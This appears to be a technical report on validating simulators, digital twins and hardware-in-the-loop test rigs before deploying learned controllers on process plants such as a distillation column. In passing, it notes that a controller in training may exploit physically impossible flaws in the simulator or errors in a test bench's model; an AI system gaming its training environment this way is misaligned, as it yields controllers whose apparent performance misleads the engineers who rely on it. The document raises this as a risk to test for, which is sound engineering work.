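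For the third check, the engineer runs the simulator with the feed flow, composition and setpoints recorded on days not used for tuning, and compares the results with what happened in the plant. The copied control logic can hide errors in this comparison. A simulated temperature loop will hold 110 °C even on a poor model of the column, just as the real loop did, so matching temperatures prove little. The error shows up in the steam valve position, which might be 62% in the simulator when it was 50% in the plant. The engineer should therefore compare valve positions too, or switch the simulated loops off and replay the recorded valve movements.

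Engineers can learn more about a simulator's accuracy from days with a real disturbance than from days without one. NERC (2013), which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, requires planners to check their models against actual behaviour. The standard responds to a federal directive to simulate real events and correct any model that is not as accurate as required. A chemical plant can adopt the same rule, although it will have few pump trips to simulate.

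### How close the match has to be

The most detailed published tolerances come from nuclear power, where operators take licensing examinations on simulators. The governing American standard is ANSI/ANS-3.5, and Elliott (1980) circulated a draft revision with numerical limits in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training*. The draft sets the tightest limit for "critical parameters", meaning those that operators must watch continuously to run the plant by hand and those that feed the safety systems. Emerson Automation Experts quote a similar standard for fossil-fuel power stations, ANSI/ISA-77.02, and add their own rule of thumb for process plants.

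| Source | Steady state | Transients |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott, nuclear draft | Critical parameters within 2% of the plant and others within 10%; no more than 2% drift in 60 minutes at full power; main mass and energy balances satisfied | Changes in the expected direction, size and time; no breach of physical laws; no missed or false alarms or trips |
| ANSI/ISA-77.02, fossil-fuel power | Critical parameters within 2% of the instrument's range | Expected direction; no missed or false alarms or automatic actions; overall timing within 20% |
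| Emerson Automation Experts, process plants | About 5% on pressure, flow, temperature and level after reasonable tuning | No figure |

Later editions of the nuclear standard keep this approach. Staff at the American nuclear regulator, NRC, cited a 2% tolerance for certain steady-state parameters when they answered questions about the 1998 edition. They accepted less detailed checks for complicated emergencies, where comparing every curve in detail may be impractical. If no plant data exist, experts can confirm that the key values moved in the expected direction and that the right alarms appeared. The standard is therefore least strict for the events with the least plant data. The current edition, ANSI/ANS-3.5-2018 (American Nuclear Society, 2019), also includes simulator testing after real events and requirements on the limits of simulation. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposes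 to endorse it.

These tolerances are meant for training operators, who, according to Elliott's draft, should not notice a difference from the real control room. A learned controller needs a different kind of accuracy. On a tray that runs at 110 °C, a 2% tolerance allows an error of 2.2 °C, while the criteria sheet for the example column allows a mean square error of 0.10 °C², which is a root mean square error of about 0.3 °C. A constant offset of 2.2 °C may do little harm, because the team can correct for it. An error in how far the temperature moves for a given change in steam is more serious, and steady-state tolerances at a few loads do not limit it directly. A controller in training can also exploit flaws that no operator would find. If the simulated column makes purer product at some impossible combination of pressure and reflux, the controller may well find it over thousands of trials,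 so the simulator should stop or raise a warning when the process leaves the range that its models cover.

In *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has the user first evaluate the risks of the application and derive from them the level of confidence required in the model. The supplier's maturity is then compared with that level. Next, the model goes through qualification (whether the concept suits the purpose), verification (whether the software implements the concept correctly) and validation (whether the results match reality). In a later presentation, DNV ties the confidence level to the risk "that the model is fooling the user". This risk is high for a learned controller because nobody watches most of the training.

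The process industries have no obvious equivalent of the nuclear standard to set numerical tolerances for a simulated chemical plant. DNV (2023) offers a recommended practice for digital twins. ABS (2024), another classification society, describes its guidance as a framework to tailor to each use, not as prescriptive requirements. An owner therefore has to write the tolerances into the simulator contract. For a learned controller, they should cover the dead time and the size of each valve's effect as well as the steady state.

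### Long free-running predictions

One-step and free-running prediction are two ways to measure a model's accuracy over a recorded day. In one-step prediction, the model starts from the real measurement at every sample. In free-running prediction, it uses real measurements only at the start and then builds on its own output. Training a controller requires a model that is accurate in free-running prediction, because a simulated column has no real measurements to correct it.

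Small errors in each prediction can grow large over a long simulation. Suppose extra steam adds 0.1 °C a minute to a tray's temperature, and 95% of any deviation from normal remains after each minute. The deviation settles at 0.1/0.05 = 2 °C. If a fitted model uses 97% instead, it predicts 2.04 °C one minute after starting from 2 °C, an error most sensors would hardly detect. But when the same model runs on its own predictions, the deviation settles at 0.1/0.03 = 3.3 °C.

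Simethy and colleagues measured how this affects a real plant. The Avedøre works serves the equivalent of 350,000 people and removes nitrogen by switching the air supply to its tanks on and off. The data have 906,815 time steps at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes, with 43% of the values missing. The model takes as input 512 past steps, the future control settings, and future outside influences such as the incoming flow. It then predicts five quantities for up to 1,000 steps without further measurements.

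Simethy and colleagues removed three components in turn and retrained the model each time. The first feeds the planned control moves into every step of the prediction, and removing it raised the error at 1,000 steps by 11.0%. The second penalises the model for giving different answers when it covers the same period in one run or in two, and removing it raised the error by 11.7%. The third switches between sub-models as the plant changes phase, and removing it raised the error by 5.2%. At 100 steps, none of the three made a noticeable difference. The researchers conclude that long-horizon stability and one-step fit are separate properties, and that a developer who checks only short predictions will not discover which components matter.

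The conclusion is sound, but these experiments only partly support it. Their shortest reported horizon is 100 steps, or more than three hours, so they did not measure one-step accuracy. An increase of 5 to 12% is also much smaller than would be expected from a model that runs out of control. The rival models in the study failed differently. In two example periods, both produced nearly flat lines for all five quantities while the real plant cycled, which is stable behavior but useless for training a controller.

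A single average also hides differences between measurements. Over the full 33 hours, predictions of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen were better than assuming that nothing would change, but predictions of nitrous oxide and suspended solids failed the researchers' test of usefulness. Finally, only 4.4% of the candidate test periods had complete data, and periods when every sensor worked may well be calmer than those when several failed. A free-running test for the column should last at least as long as a training run, with results given separately for each measurement.

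### The sign and size of each control effect

A model can pass all these checks and still predict the wrong response to a valve change. To test for this, an engineer runs the model twice from the same starting point, changing one input in the second run, and compares the difference between the runs with the response expected from physics and with the step tests. On the column, more steam should raise the tray temperature and more reflux should lower it, by roughly the right amount at every feed rate.

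Ali and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their hotel system. A small computer in each of two hotels runs a five-minute cycle. Alongside the valve controller, one learned model forecasts temperatures and another estimates how much energy the building would have used without the controller. Fixed software outside the learned parts stops each valve command from changing by more than 10 percentage points. The shadow trial began in September 2026 and covers 104 air-conditioning units at one of the hotels.

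The first version of the controller trained on a surrogate of each unit, which the team built from the building's log. To predict what would follow a given valve position, the surrogate found the seven most similar recorded moments and used the changes that came after them. On some units it had learned that hot rooms go with open valves, not that opening a valve cools a room. On most units, the valve had no effect in the surrogate. The surrogate also got energy use wrong. Valve opening and energy moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units, with a correlation of −0.19, while in the original data the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.97. Training a controller to save energy on such a unit would have favored opening the valve.

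The cause lies in the way the building collected the data. Let T be the room's temperature above its setpoint, u the extra valve opening, d the warming from sun and guests, and g the cooling effect of each point of opening. For a simple controller that opens the valve in proportion to the temperature, two equations hold at once:

T = d − g·u (the room)

u = K·T (the controller)

T therefore equals u/K in every record, so the slope of T against u is positive and depends only on the controller's tuning, not on g. With g = 0.05 °C per point and K = 10 points per °C, opening the valve by 10 points cools the room by 0.5 °C. But on a mild afternoon with d = 1.5 °C, the log shows the room 1 °C too warm and the valve 10 points further open. On a hot afternoon with d = 3 °C, it shows the room 2 °C too warm and the valve 20 points further open. A model fitted to only these two columns will predict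 that each extra 10 points of opening warms the room by 1 °C.

The hotels' existing loops also have an integral term, which keeps adjusting the valve until the temperature is back at its setpoint. Records taken after the temperature settles therefore show many valve positions at almost the same temperature, as if the valve did nothing. The old controller also nearly always did the same thing in the same situation, which is a problem for a lookup model. The log has no examples of a closed valve in a hot room, so the model returns the nearest record with an open valve. Either effect could explain the units on which the valve had no influence.

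Data in which the valve moves independently of the temperature would help, for example from step tests or small random changes to the setpoints. Recording the causes of the disturbance, such as occupancy, also helps. More data of the same kind would not, because ten years of feedback control contain the same pattern as one. A developer can also use physics to impose the correct sign. Ali and colleagues did this for energy, which corrected the direction and cut the error over six hours about sixfold.

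The team eventually retired the surrogate. Policies trained from scratch drifted into conditions the log did not cover, and every remedy that worked pulled them back to recorded conditions, where a simulator was unnecessary. The surrogate also took 112 seconds to start, and each new site needed its own training campaign on a graphics processor. The version that now trains every night learns directly from the records. The team overstates the records' reliability in calling them "the one teacher always correct about causality". A record shows what followed the old controller's action, not what a different action would have done, and an algorithm that compares actions across records can still confuse a valve's effect with the reason somebody opened it.

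The wastewater model may have the same fault. Air normally helps bacteria to convert ammonium, so raising the oxygen setpoint would usually lower the ammonium level. In both periods Simethy and colleagues examined, the model predicted the opposite, with ammonium rising and falling with the setpoint. They suggest that the alternating phases could explain this, and warn that the responses are "learned associations, not causal guarantees". A simpler explanation is that the plant adds air when ammonium is high, though they did not test this. When they used the model to rank eight operating plans, a slightly lower setpoint came second and a slightly higher one last. A controller trained on this model could learn to cut the air supply, which would appear to save energy and clean the water, and then breach the discharge limit at the real plant.

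### Reusing an operator training simulator

Many plants already own a suitable physical model in their operator training simulator, which staff use to practise handling startups, faults and shutdowns. It includes a copy of the plant's control logic and a library of equipment failures, and experienced operators have had the chance to point out where it doesn't behave like the plant.

For Shell Scotford's glycol unit, a team reused an operator training simulator when developing a learned controller to manage a distillation column after it loses its feed. The controller takes over from an automatic procedure, keeps the column stable with all the condensed liquid returning as reflux, and restarts it when the feed comes back, while using as little energy as possible. The team trained the controller on a cut-down dynamic simulation of the column, under many normal and upset conditions. They then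 tested it on a version of the training simulator and compared it with benchmark data from operators. AVEVA reports that the controller's performance was highly satisfactory in the majority of cases and that it sometimes controlled the process more tightly than the operators did.

Training on one model and testing on a fuller one is good practice because it can expose a controller that depends on a quirk of the smaller model, but it will miss any error that both models share. Two models of the same column from one supplier's software probably share several. AVEVA's summary also doesn't explain the unsatisfactory cases, which would be the most useful to know about. NVIDIA's *Spotlight* describes another controller trained on AVEVA's simulator, which stabilised a simulated distillation system twice as fast as a manual operator. Both accounts come from companies with products to sell, and pilots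 of the second controller at real plants were still to come.

Before reusing a training simulator, a team should find out when it was last updated. Elliott's draft requires the owner of a nuclear simulator to evaluate every change to the plant and to repeat the performance tests at least every four years. A chemical plant may have replaced a valve or retuned a loop since its operators last trained, without any rule requiring it to update the model. The team should also check the cut-down version. NRC staff expect the same tests to give similar results before and after a simulator moves to a new computer, and a team can likewise run identical step tests on the full and reduced models. If the steam valve has a different effect in the two models, the team has to use data from the column to decide which is right before training starts.

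## Judging what a product sold as a digital twin can do

An owner who wants to buy a simulator rather than build one will often find it sold as a digital twin. The term usually means a model of one plant, kept up to date with that plant's data. Suppliers also use it for operator training simulators, dashboards, 3D drawings linked to equipment manuals, and software that adjusts a process automatically. Engineers can test a learned controller on only some of these, so a buyer has to find out what the product does.

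### From NASA to the sales brochure

The idea of a digital twin is older than the term. In *The Digital Twin Concept*, Tonka and Schyns note that some authors trace it to the 1960s, when NASA built physical copies on Earth of its Apollo systems in space. Most credit Michael Grieves, who in 2002 described a physical object, a virtual copy of it and a flow of data between the two. According to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), the term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from NASA planning work co-led by John Vickers. NASA meant an "ultra-realistic" simulation of an individual vehicle that would use sensor data and fleet history to mirror that vehicle's life.

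Very different products can meet Grieves's three-element definition of a digital twin. *Digital twin—The dream and the reality* (2023) applies several definitions to an imaginary forest machine. A parts list and service history, shown beside live sensor readings, would satisfy Grieves's definition, and so would a detailed real-time simulation of the loads on the machine's frame. Only the simulation could predict the result of a move the machine has not yet made, and training a controller requires such predictions.

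### Model, shadow or twin

*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter classification based on which data move automatically. The examples in the table's last column apply it to the distillation column.

| Category | Plant data into the model | Results back to the plant | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | A training simulator that an engineer updates after each shutdown |
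| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | Software that reads the sensors and recommends a steam flow to the operator |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | Software that reads the sensors, updates its model and writes the steam setpoint |

Few systems met the strict definition. *Properties and Characteristics of Digital Twins* (Schweiger and Barth, 2023) reports that 8 of the 43 publications in the 2018 review (19%) explicitly described automatic connections in both directions. It also cites a 2019 review by Enders and Hoßbach of 87 applications presented as digital twins, of which 25 (29%) had a two-way connection, 39 had a one-way connection and 23 had none. The higher share of two-way systems in the 2019 review isn't good evidence of progress, because the 2018 review covered manufacturing and the 2019 review covered a wider range of industries.

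The classification also does not depend on accuracy. A nuclear training simulator with no live connection counts only as a digital model, even if it reproduces its plant very closely. A product with automatic connections in both directions can still have the wrong sign for the effect of a valve.

### What suppliers promise and what surveys find

Yokogawa's *Digital Twin for Process Industry* describes a digital twin as mirroring a real process and having "full knowledge of its historical performance". Few plants could supply that knowledge, as the gaps in the Copenhagen wastewater records show. Yokogawa is more cautious about its long-term vision of one multi-purpose twin, which it says is unrealistic to expect in a single step.

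*Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026) describes a "living digital twin" with "the capacity to intervene in the physical world". It is a sponsored article that MIT Technology Review Insights, the magazine's custom-content arm, produced with AVEVA. But AVEVA's chief product officer, Rob McGreevy, expects AI to work mostly in an advisory role for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, repetitive tasks. He also says that "a lot more proof points, testing, and validation" are needed.

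Suppliers also use the term for models of plants that are not yet running. *Siemens to digitalize one of Europe's largest renewable hydrogen projects* (2026) announces a "physics-based digital twin" for a Portuguese hydrogen plant that has not started operating. Such a model can be valuable, particularly for testing control software before startup. But the plant has no operating records to compare the model with, so the model's accuracy depends on design data and experience from other plants.

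Schweiger and Barth searched about 1,300 company websites, mostly Swiss, and found 90 definitions of "digital twin". Real-time updating appeared in 23 of these, a one-to-one copy of reality in 19, and a copy good enough for its purpose in only 8. Just 8 definitions mentioned the data link, and 6 of those described it as two-way. A company may have left a data link out of its definition because customers take it for granted, so these counts show which features companies choose to advertise rather than how the products work.

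Reif, Dittler and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins*, asked people how they use their models. They invited about 200 contacts from their own professional network in Germany and received 30 valid replies, 17 of them from academics. Only 7 of the 30 synchronised their models with the physical equipment. Most used models during design and development, and use was much lower later in the equipment's life. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small but describe the trend as representative. Thirty replies from their own contacts, more than half of them academics, can't support that claim.

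None of these studies looks specifically at running process plants, so the owner of a distillation column cannot use them to judge how likely a given product is to work. *Defining Digital Twin* (Dixon, 2026), an article for the trade site Automation.com, reports that oil, gas and utility firms got the expected benefits from only 11% of their digital twin projects, but gives no source. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) reaches a less precise but better-supported judgement. Its committee repeatedly heard from experts that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of success, although some have delivered practical value.

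### COMPAS at Evonik Oxeno

In November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, a system that its Oxeno business uses in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One application is producing 1-butene, a chemical raw material. It comes from a mixture of hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms, and separating them takes a lot of energy because many have very similar properties.

The engineers began with a conventional simulation, based on physical models and measured material data, and checked it against operating data. They then simulated more than one million operating scenarios and trained fast models to reproduce the results. Calculations that used to take hours now take seconds. COMPAS continuously reads process data and uses a dashboard to show operators an efficient way to run the plant, and the operators decide what to do. The company reports that in the first applications, steam consumption per unit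 of product fell by about 6% and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%. The team expects savings of 9 to 18% in the long term.

Evonik calls the result "a kind of digital twin". Under the 2018 classification it is a digital shadow, because a person transfers its output back to the plant. It still shows that a model trained on a slow physical simulation can be fast enough for a control room, and operators at two sites use it.

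The steam saving is plausible. Evonik says that operators often run such plants with a safety margin on product quality, which uses extra energy, and that COMPAS helps them find a better balance. But a smaller margin leaves less room for error when the feed changes, so the steam figure needs to be read alongside the amount of off-specification product before and after. A fair comparison would need similar feeds in both periods, and valves and control loops in the same condition. The steam and CO₂ percentages probably have different bases, since both would have fallen by the same proportion if all the CO₂ came from the same steam at the same plants.

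The million scenarios cover the possible combinations of inputs only coarsely. Ten values for each of six inputs give a million combinations, and with twelve inputs a million runs allow only about three values each. Evonik points out that historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, which is a good reason to simulate the others. But engineers can't check the simulation against the plant in those other states, so the fast models depend entirely on the physics being right there.

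A 6% steam saving doesn't show that a system like COMPAS is suitable for testing a learned controller. Predicting the ten minutes after a reflux pump trips is much harder than recommending an efficient operating point, which a model can do well without representing how quickly temperatures and pressures change. To find out whether the model can also make that prediction, a team would need step responses and recorded upsets.

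### The case for a one-way model

Some practitioners object to treating a one-way system as an unfinished twin. Dixon argues that the original concept requires a model that behaves like the plant, plant data to keep it accurate, and information from the model that affects the plant. An operator who reads a recommendation and acts on it satisfies the last condition. Dixon considers automatic feedback undesirable with current technology, and says that no application in manufacturing meets the strictest definition in use, which requires the model to learn from live data without human review, send its results back automatically and cover the entire process.

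Dixon's main concern is bad data. Sensors drift, and readings taken while a process is down are useless for training, so a model that learns from everything "learns garbage". Dixon therefore wants a person to clean the data and approve each new version of the model. For some applications, retraining every three or six months may be enough.

This argument is strongest against a system that both updates its own model and acts on the plant. Model predictive control, which Dixon counts as a digital twin, acts automatically, but an engineer can review each new version of its model before it goes into service. If a self-updating model only gives advice, the operator can ignore it. Without either safeguard, a drifting thermometer could corrupt the model, which could then move the steam valve before anyone had reviewed the change. Dixon's own definition, however, is broad enough to include a single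 PID loop, so a buyer learns very little from knowing that a product meets it.

Testing a learned controller does not require the automatic return path, because the controller acts on the model. The team should disconnect the path so that none of the controller's commands reach the real column. The team also needs to freeze the model during the tests, because if it recalibrates overnight, a controller that fails on Monday may pass on Tuesday without having improved.

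Live updating can also make a weak model look good. Suppose a supplier's screen shows the predicted tray temperature following the measured one all afternoon. If the software corrects itself with a new measurement every minute, the demonstration proves only that it can predict one minute ahead. The buyer should ask for a free-running prediction over several hours instead.

### What the National Academies and DNV ask for

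The National Academies' definition is less strict about automation than the 2018 classification. It requires two-way interaction, but a person may carry out the step from the model back to the plant, so an advisory system can qualify. The committee asks for more evidence than the classification does. Like DNV, it asks for verification of the software and validation against reality, and it judges validation by the intended use. A model that is accurate enough for planning steam purchases may be too inaccurate for testing a pressure controller. The committee also asks for uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how far the predictions could be wrong and how much each source of error contributes.

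Uncertainty can change a decision even when the prediction stays the same. Suppose the model predicts that the column's pressure will peak at 1.74 bar after a partial loss of cooling, and the limit is 1.8 bar. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 bar, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.1%. With a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, it is about 12%. If the supplier gives only the predicted 1.74 bar, the buyer cannot tell which case applies.

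The National Academies' committee wants this work to continue for as long as the twin is in use. Equipment wears, operators replace sensors, and the plant may enter states far from those in the original tests. Connecting the model to the plant in both directions can also create new instabilities. The committee found that little published work covers how to maintain twins, and that the field lacks standards for reporting this kind of evidence. Buyers therefore have to specify the evidence they want.

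DNV's recommended practice, DNV-RP-A204, offers a framework for judging digital twins. DNV first published it in 2020 with the engineering company TechnipFMC. JPT's *DNV GL Launches Industry's First Recommended Practice for Digital Twins* quotes the reasoning that oil and gas equipment undergoes rigorous assurance throughout its life, while its digital counterparts have faced no such requirement. DNV says the October 2023 edition covers the maturity of the organisations that develop and maintain the twin, the twin's quality, the risk of relying on its information, its integration and deployment, and its operation and maintenance. DNV's *Taking digital twins from hype to real value* explains that the requirements depend on how critical the application is. SAFETY4SEA describes the practice as a contractual reference between suppliers and users, so a buyer can make it binding by writing it into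 the purchase contract.

A buyer who sees a claim of compliance should check what it applies to. Cognite (2023) announced that Cognite Data Fusion, which combines industrial data from different sources, was the first software platform to comply with DNV-RP-A204. Its compliance may be good evidence about the data handling, but it can't show that a model running on the platform predicts the temperatures in a particular column.

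### Questions for the supplier

A supplier can confidently answer yes to most questions about a digital twin. This is harder when the buyer asks for a document, and a supplier's failure to provide one is also informative.

| Question | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which data move automatically, and in which direction? | A list of every signal the software reads or writes |
| Does the model calculate changes over time, or only steady states? | A model description with the step response for each valve |
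| Over what range is the model valid? | A validity statement with the tested range of each input, the tested combinations and the software's behaviour outside them |
| When did somebody last recalibrate it? | A recalibration log with the reason, the changed parameters, the errors before and after, and the approver's name |
| How large are its errors in upsets that nobody used to fit it? | A test report on held-out upsets, with the largest error for each measurement |
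| How reliable are its stated uncertainties? | A comparison of past predictions, and their stated ranges, with what happened |
| Can the buyer freeze a version and run it offline? | The licence terms and a record of run times |
| What does upkeep cost, and who does the work? | A maintenance contract with annual fees, the plant's own hours and a named owner |
| Can the buyer keep using the model if the supplier drops the product? | Contract terms for exporting the equations and parameters in an open format |

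The question about upsets needs the most care because an average can hide large errors during them. Suppose a model's temperature error is 0.3 °C during 7,990 hours of normal running and 8 °C during 10 hours of upsets. The average over the year is 0.31 °C, which looks excellent. A buyer can learn more by testing the model on a few upsets from the plant's own records and keeping the outcomes secret. The supplier receives the starting conditions, the disturbance and the recorded valve movements, and has to predict the temperatures and pressures. This only works if the supplier has not used those events to tune the model, so the buyer should set them aside before handing over any data.

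The recalibration log should include the errors just before each recalibration, because almost any model looks accurate just afterwards. Engineers can also use the log to spot when recalibration has covered up a fault. If the steam meter starts to read 5% high, an automatic routine may lower the modelled heat transfer until the model matches the readings again, which makes the model wrong about the reboiler. Tanner and Newbery, two members of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, advise in *Digital Twins in the Chemical Process Industries* that even automated updates need human oversight and periodic sanity checks. They also want someone to be responsible for the twin and to make sure it reflects every change to the plant.

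That person's time can use up much of the benefit. If the example column processes 10 tonnes of feed an hour for 8,000 hours a year and uses 200 kg of steam per tonne, it needs 16,000 tonnes of steam a year. A 6% saving is 960 tonnes, worth €28,800 at an illustrative price of €30 a tonne. If an engineer costs €100,000 a year, a quarter of their time would cost €25,000, before any licence fee. On a column that uses twenty times as much steam, the same upkeep would cost less than 5% of the saving.

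## Testing the control software and hardware against a simulated plant

A controller that performs well on an accurate simulator can still fail in its first hour at the plant because a temperature arrives in the wrong units or the DCS does not apply its output. During training, the policy usually exchanges numbers directly with the simulator. At the plant, they pass through transmitters, wiring, networks and other software, any of which can be faulty. Engineers look for these faults by replacing parts of the training set-up with the plant's real control software and hardware while still simulating the column.

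### From model-in-the-loop to hardware-in-the-loop

In model-in-the-loop (MIL) testing, the policy runs with the simulated column and a simplified model of the DCS loops. This is the cheapest way to identify a bad policy. In software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, the team uses ordinary computers to run the programs it will later install, including the DCS configuration and the packaged learned controller. Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing adds the real control computers, their networks and their input and output cards.

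*State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes testing a learned controller for a fusion device in simulation. The researchers added measurement noise and a 2-millisecond delay, and the controller kept the plasma within safe limits with moderate vertical oscillations. They concluded that the controller was suitable for the hardware. But the simulated delay is an assumption, so the test could not reveal a longer delay in the real equipment. Increasing the simulated delay until control fails would at least show how much delay the controller can tolerate.

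Simulated time can also hide a slow controller. Wünsch's doctoral thesis on virtual commissioning describes simulations in which each program pauses while the others calculate, so engineers can use detailed models that run slower than the plant. But if the learned controller takes 20 seconds to calculate an action, the simulated column pauses until it finishes, while a real column would keep running. An HIL simulator runs in real time and exposes the delay. An eight-hour test then takes eight hours, so it makes sense to run thousands of cases in software and repeat only a selection on the hardware.

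Some teams also train the policy on the hardware, so it learns with the real interface in place. In *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learning program adjusted an engine's air-flow setpoints on an HIL bench that contained a real engine control unit. However, a good result on the bench used for training is weak evidence, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the bench's engine model.

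Engineers use "HIL" inconsistently. *LC-Opt* (2025), which provides a benchmark for controlling liquid cooling in data centres, describes a plan with an HIL stage between simulation and shadow mode. That stage uses a physical testbed, so some of the cooling equipment is real too. A buyer who reads "HIL tested" in a brochure should ask which parts were real.

*Virtual Commissioning and the Use of Extended Reality and Automated Testing* (Kunz, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 30 German practitioners, 55% of whom used virtual commissioning. Of those users, 69% did software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing and 31% did hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing. The most common barrier, at 89%, was the effort of building models. Most respondents worked in machinery, cars or electrical engineering, so the figures may not apply to chemical plants.

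### Three ways to reproduce the DCS

A learned controller that writes setpoints depends on the DCS loops below it, so the test needs a faithful copy of them. L3Harris' *Simulator DCS Solutions*, a guide from a supplier of nuclear plant simulators, compares three ways to provide one, using definitions adapted from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance.

| Method | What runs in the test | Main advantage | Main drawback |
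|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | The plant's DCS software on the same hardware as in the plant | Closest match to the plant | Highest cost |
| Emulation | The plant's DCS software on ordinary computers | The same control logic without the expensive hardware | Licences can be costly, and any changes have to come from the DCS vendor or its partners |
| Simulation | A copy of the logic, rebuilt with the simulator supplier's tools | Cheap to duplicate and quick to change | The copy may contain mistakes, and building it can require the vendor's proprietary details |

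L3Harris reports that stimulation is expensive, so owners rarely choose it for the control logic. For new plants, it recommends simulation during early design and emulation later. Emulation is also the sensible default for a learned controller, because a rebuilt copy of the control logic could pass a test that the real DCS would fail. Nakashima, Ishii and Chiba describe an emulator that Hitachi developed for nuclear plants, which lets users test the actual control software.

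Stimulation and emulation both need functions that a plant's DCS does not have, such as freezing the process and returning to an earlier state. These functions need their own tests. If engineers freeze the simulated column for ten minutes while a loop's integral term keeps accumulating, the steam valve will jump when they resume the simulation, and they may blame the learned controller.

The copy also has to be ready in time to be useful. Jack Cross of Westinghouse told Nuclear Engineering International that American nuclear customers typically want a DCS upgrade on the simulator six months before the plant shuts down to install it. Work can begin before the plant exists. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a virtual control system for a proposed British X-ray laser that is still in design. An optimisation program adjusted the simulated magnets entirely through that system, although it would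 need more control information before it could run on a real machine.

### The signal path and its timing

Suppose the simulated tray is at 110 °C and the real transmitter would represent 0 to 200 °C as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps. The simulator's output card sends 12.8 milliamps to the DCS. The DCS converts the current back to 110 °C, attaches a quality flag and passes both to the learned controller. The controller returns a valve position, and a limiter checks it against the controller's authority. The DCS then sends the result as another current, which the simulator uses to move its simulated valve.

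Skjetne and Egeland (2006), in *Hardware-in-the-loop testing of marine control systems*, require at least the control computer, the operator's interface and the communication links to be real. They also say that the delay in the interface and the time step of the simulator should each be less than a tenth of the control computer's sampling time, which is less than 100 milliseconds for DCS loops that run once a second.

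A learned controller that acts every five minutes would allow 30 seconds under the same rule, which is far too slow for the control loops below it, so the fastest real controller in the test has to set the limit. Wünsch gives typical cycle times of 10 to 100 milliseconds for programmable logic controllers and about 1 millisecond for motor drives. Programmable logic controllers are the small industrial computers that run machines and pumps. To save computing power, engineers can simulate fast signals with short time steps and slow ones with longer steps.

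### What a test script contains

A test script specifies the starting state, the disturbance or fault, the correct response with its time limit, and the data to record. It also identifies the exact version of every program and model. Here is one for a frozen sensor on the example column:

1. Start with a tray temperature of 110 °C, a feed of 10 tonnes an hour and the steam valve at 50%.
2. After ten minutes, freeze the temperature signal at its current value and leave its quality flag on "good".
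3. One minute later, raise the feed by 10%.
4. Within two minutes of the freeze, an alarm must appear and the DCS must take control and hold the valve still.
5. Record the true simulated temperature, the frozen reading, the valve position, the alarms and the controller's status every second.

Switching to the old PID loop would not help here, because that loop uses the same frozen sensor. Skjetne and Egeland call a fault that disables several seemingly independent parts a common-mode failure. They want a test programme to include common-mode failures, single faults, relevant combinations of faults, every operating mode and reconstructions of reported incidents.

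Kunz and colleagues note that engineers usually run such tests by hand and mostly cover the parts they consider critical, so they can overlook other parts. Only 43% of the respondents automated any of their testing, and all of those worked for large companies. Automation is more valuable for a learned controller than for ordinary software because the team has to repeat all the tests after every retraining.

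### Thirteen planted errors at a Dutch water plant

Worm and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether detailed process models help testers find software errors. The software controlled the softening step at the Wim Mensink drinking water plant in Wijk aan Zee, where the minerals that make water hard crystallise onto grains in a reactor. A programmer who took no further part in the experiment planted 13 errors in the software. Two teams of three then tested it at the same time on the same emulated control system.

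One team's system exchanged 93 signals with models of the plant's hydraulics and water quality. The other team's simulation used 20 simple relations, such as that between a pump's speed and its flow, and had on-screen sliders for setting some measurements by hand.

The developers had already found eight of the errors in unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately. The team with the detailed models found one more, an unrealistically high maximum for a hardness measurement. The team with the simple relations found another, an outdated equipment code in an alarm. Nobody found the other three.

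Both teams also judged 78 of the same test items:

| | Good | Wrong | Not possible to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed models | 74 | 3 | 1 |
| Simple relations | 61 | 4 | 13 |

Most of the 13 items concerned physical effects that the simple relations left out, such as the sinking of the bed of grains when the flow drops. The detailed models therefore allowed a wider test, but Worm and colleagues think the extra items mainly tested the process models, not the control software. They report p = 0.21 for the difference between the good and wrong counts, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard chi-square test on the published counts gives p of about 0.5, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than they report.

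The experiment is too small to show that detailed models are useless for finding errors. Each team had only three people, so one attentive tester could change the result. Worm and colleagues also observed that the supervisors' personal approaches had a noticeable effect. The comparison of planted errors is even weaker evidence. Four of them were in parts of the software that the update had not changed, and the team with the simple relations chose not to test those parts. In the changed parts, only one error remained for the two teams to find after the unit tests.

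All three undiscovered errors were in the unchanged software. Owners who add a learned controller to an existing DCS should test the old logic too, because the new controller may take the plant into conditions that the old controller avoided.

### Why a rough model can test an alarm but not train a controller

Worm and colleagues explain their result by noting that most control logic responds when a measurement crosses a threshold, so the exact value matters little. To test a high-temperature alarm set at 115 °C on the column, for example, a tester needs to raise the simulated temperature past 115 °C and check that the alarm appears. The test works equally well if the simulated tray takes four minutes or eight to get there, or if the tester moves a slider. Water treatment is also slow enough that it rarely needs a response within minutes. Worm and colleagues expect detailed models to be more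 useful for faster processes, such as membrane filtration.

Training or tuning a controller is different because the right move depends on the size and timing of the plant's response. Suppose each extra point of steam valve opening raises the temperature by 0.25 °C in the simulator but by 0.5 °C in the real column. The alarm test would pass with either value, but a controller trained on the simulator may learn to correct a temperature that is 1 °C too low by opening the valve 4 points. On the real column, this raises the temperature by 2 °C and leaves it 1 °C too high. The controller then closes the valve by 4 points, which makes the temperature 1 °C too low again, and the oscillation never dies out.

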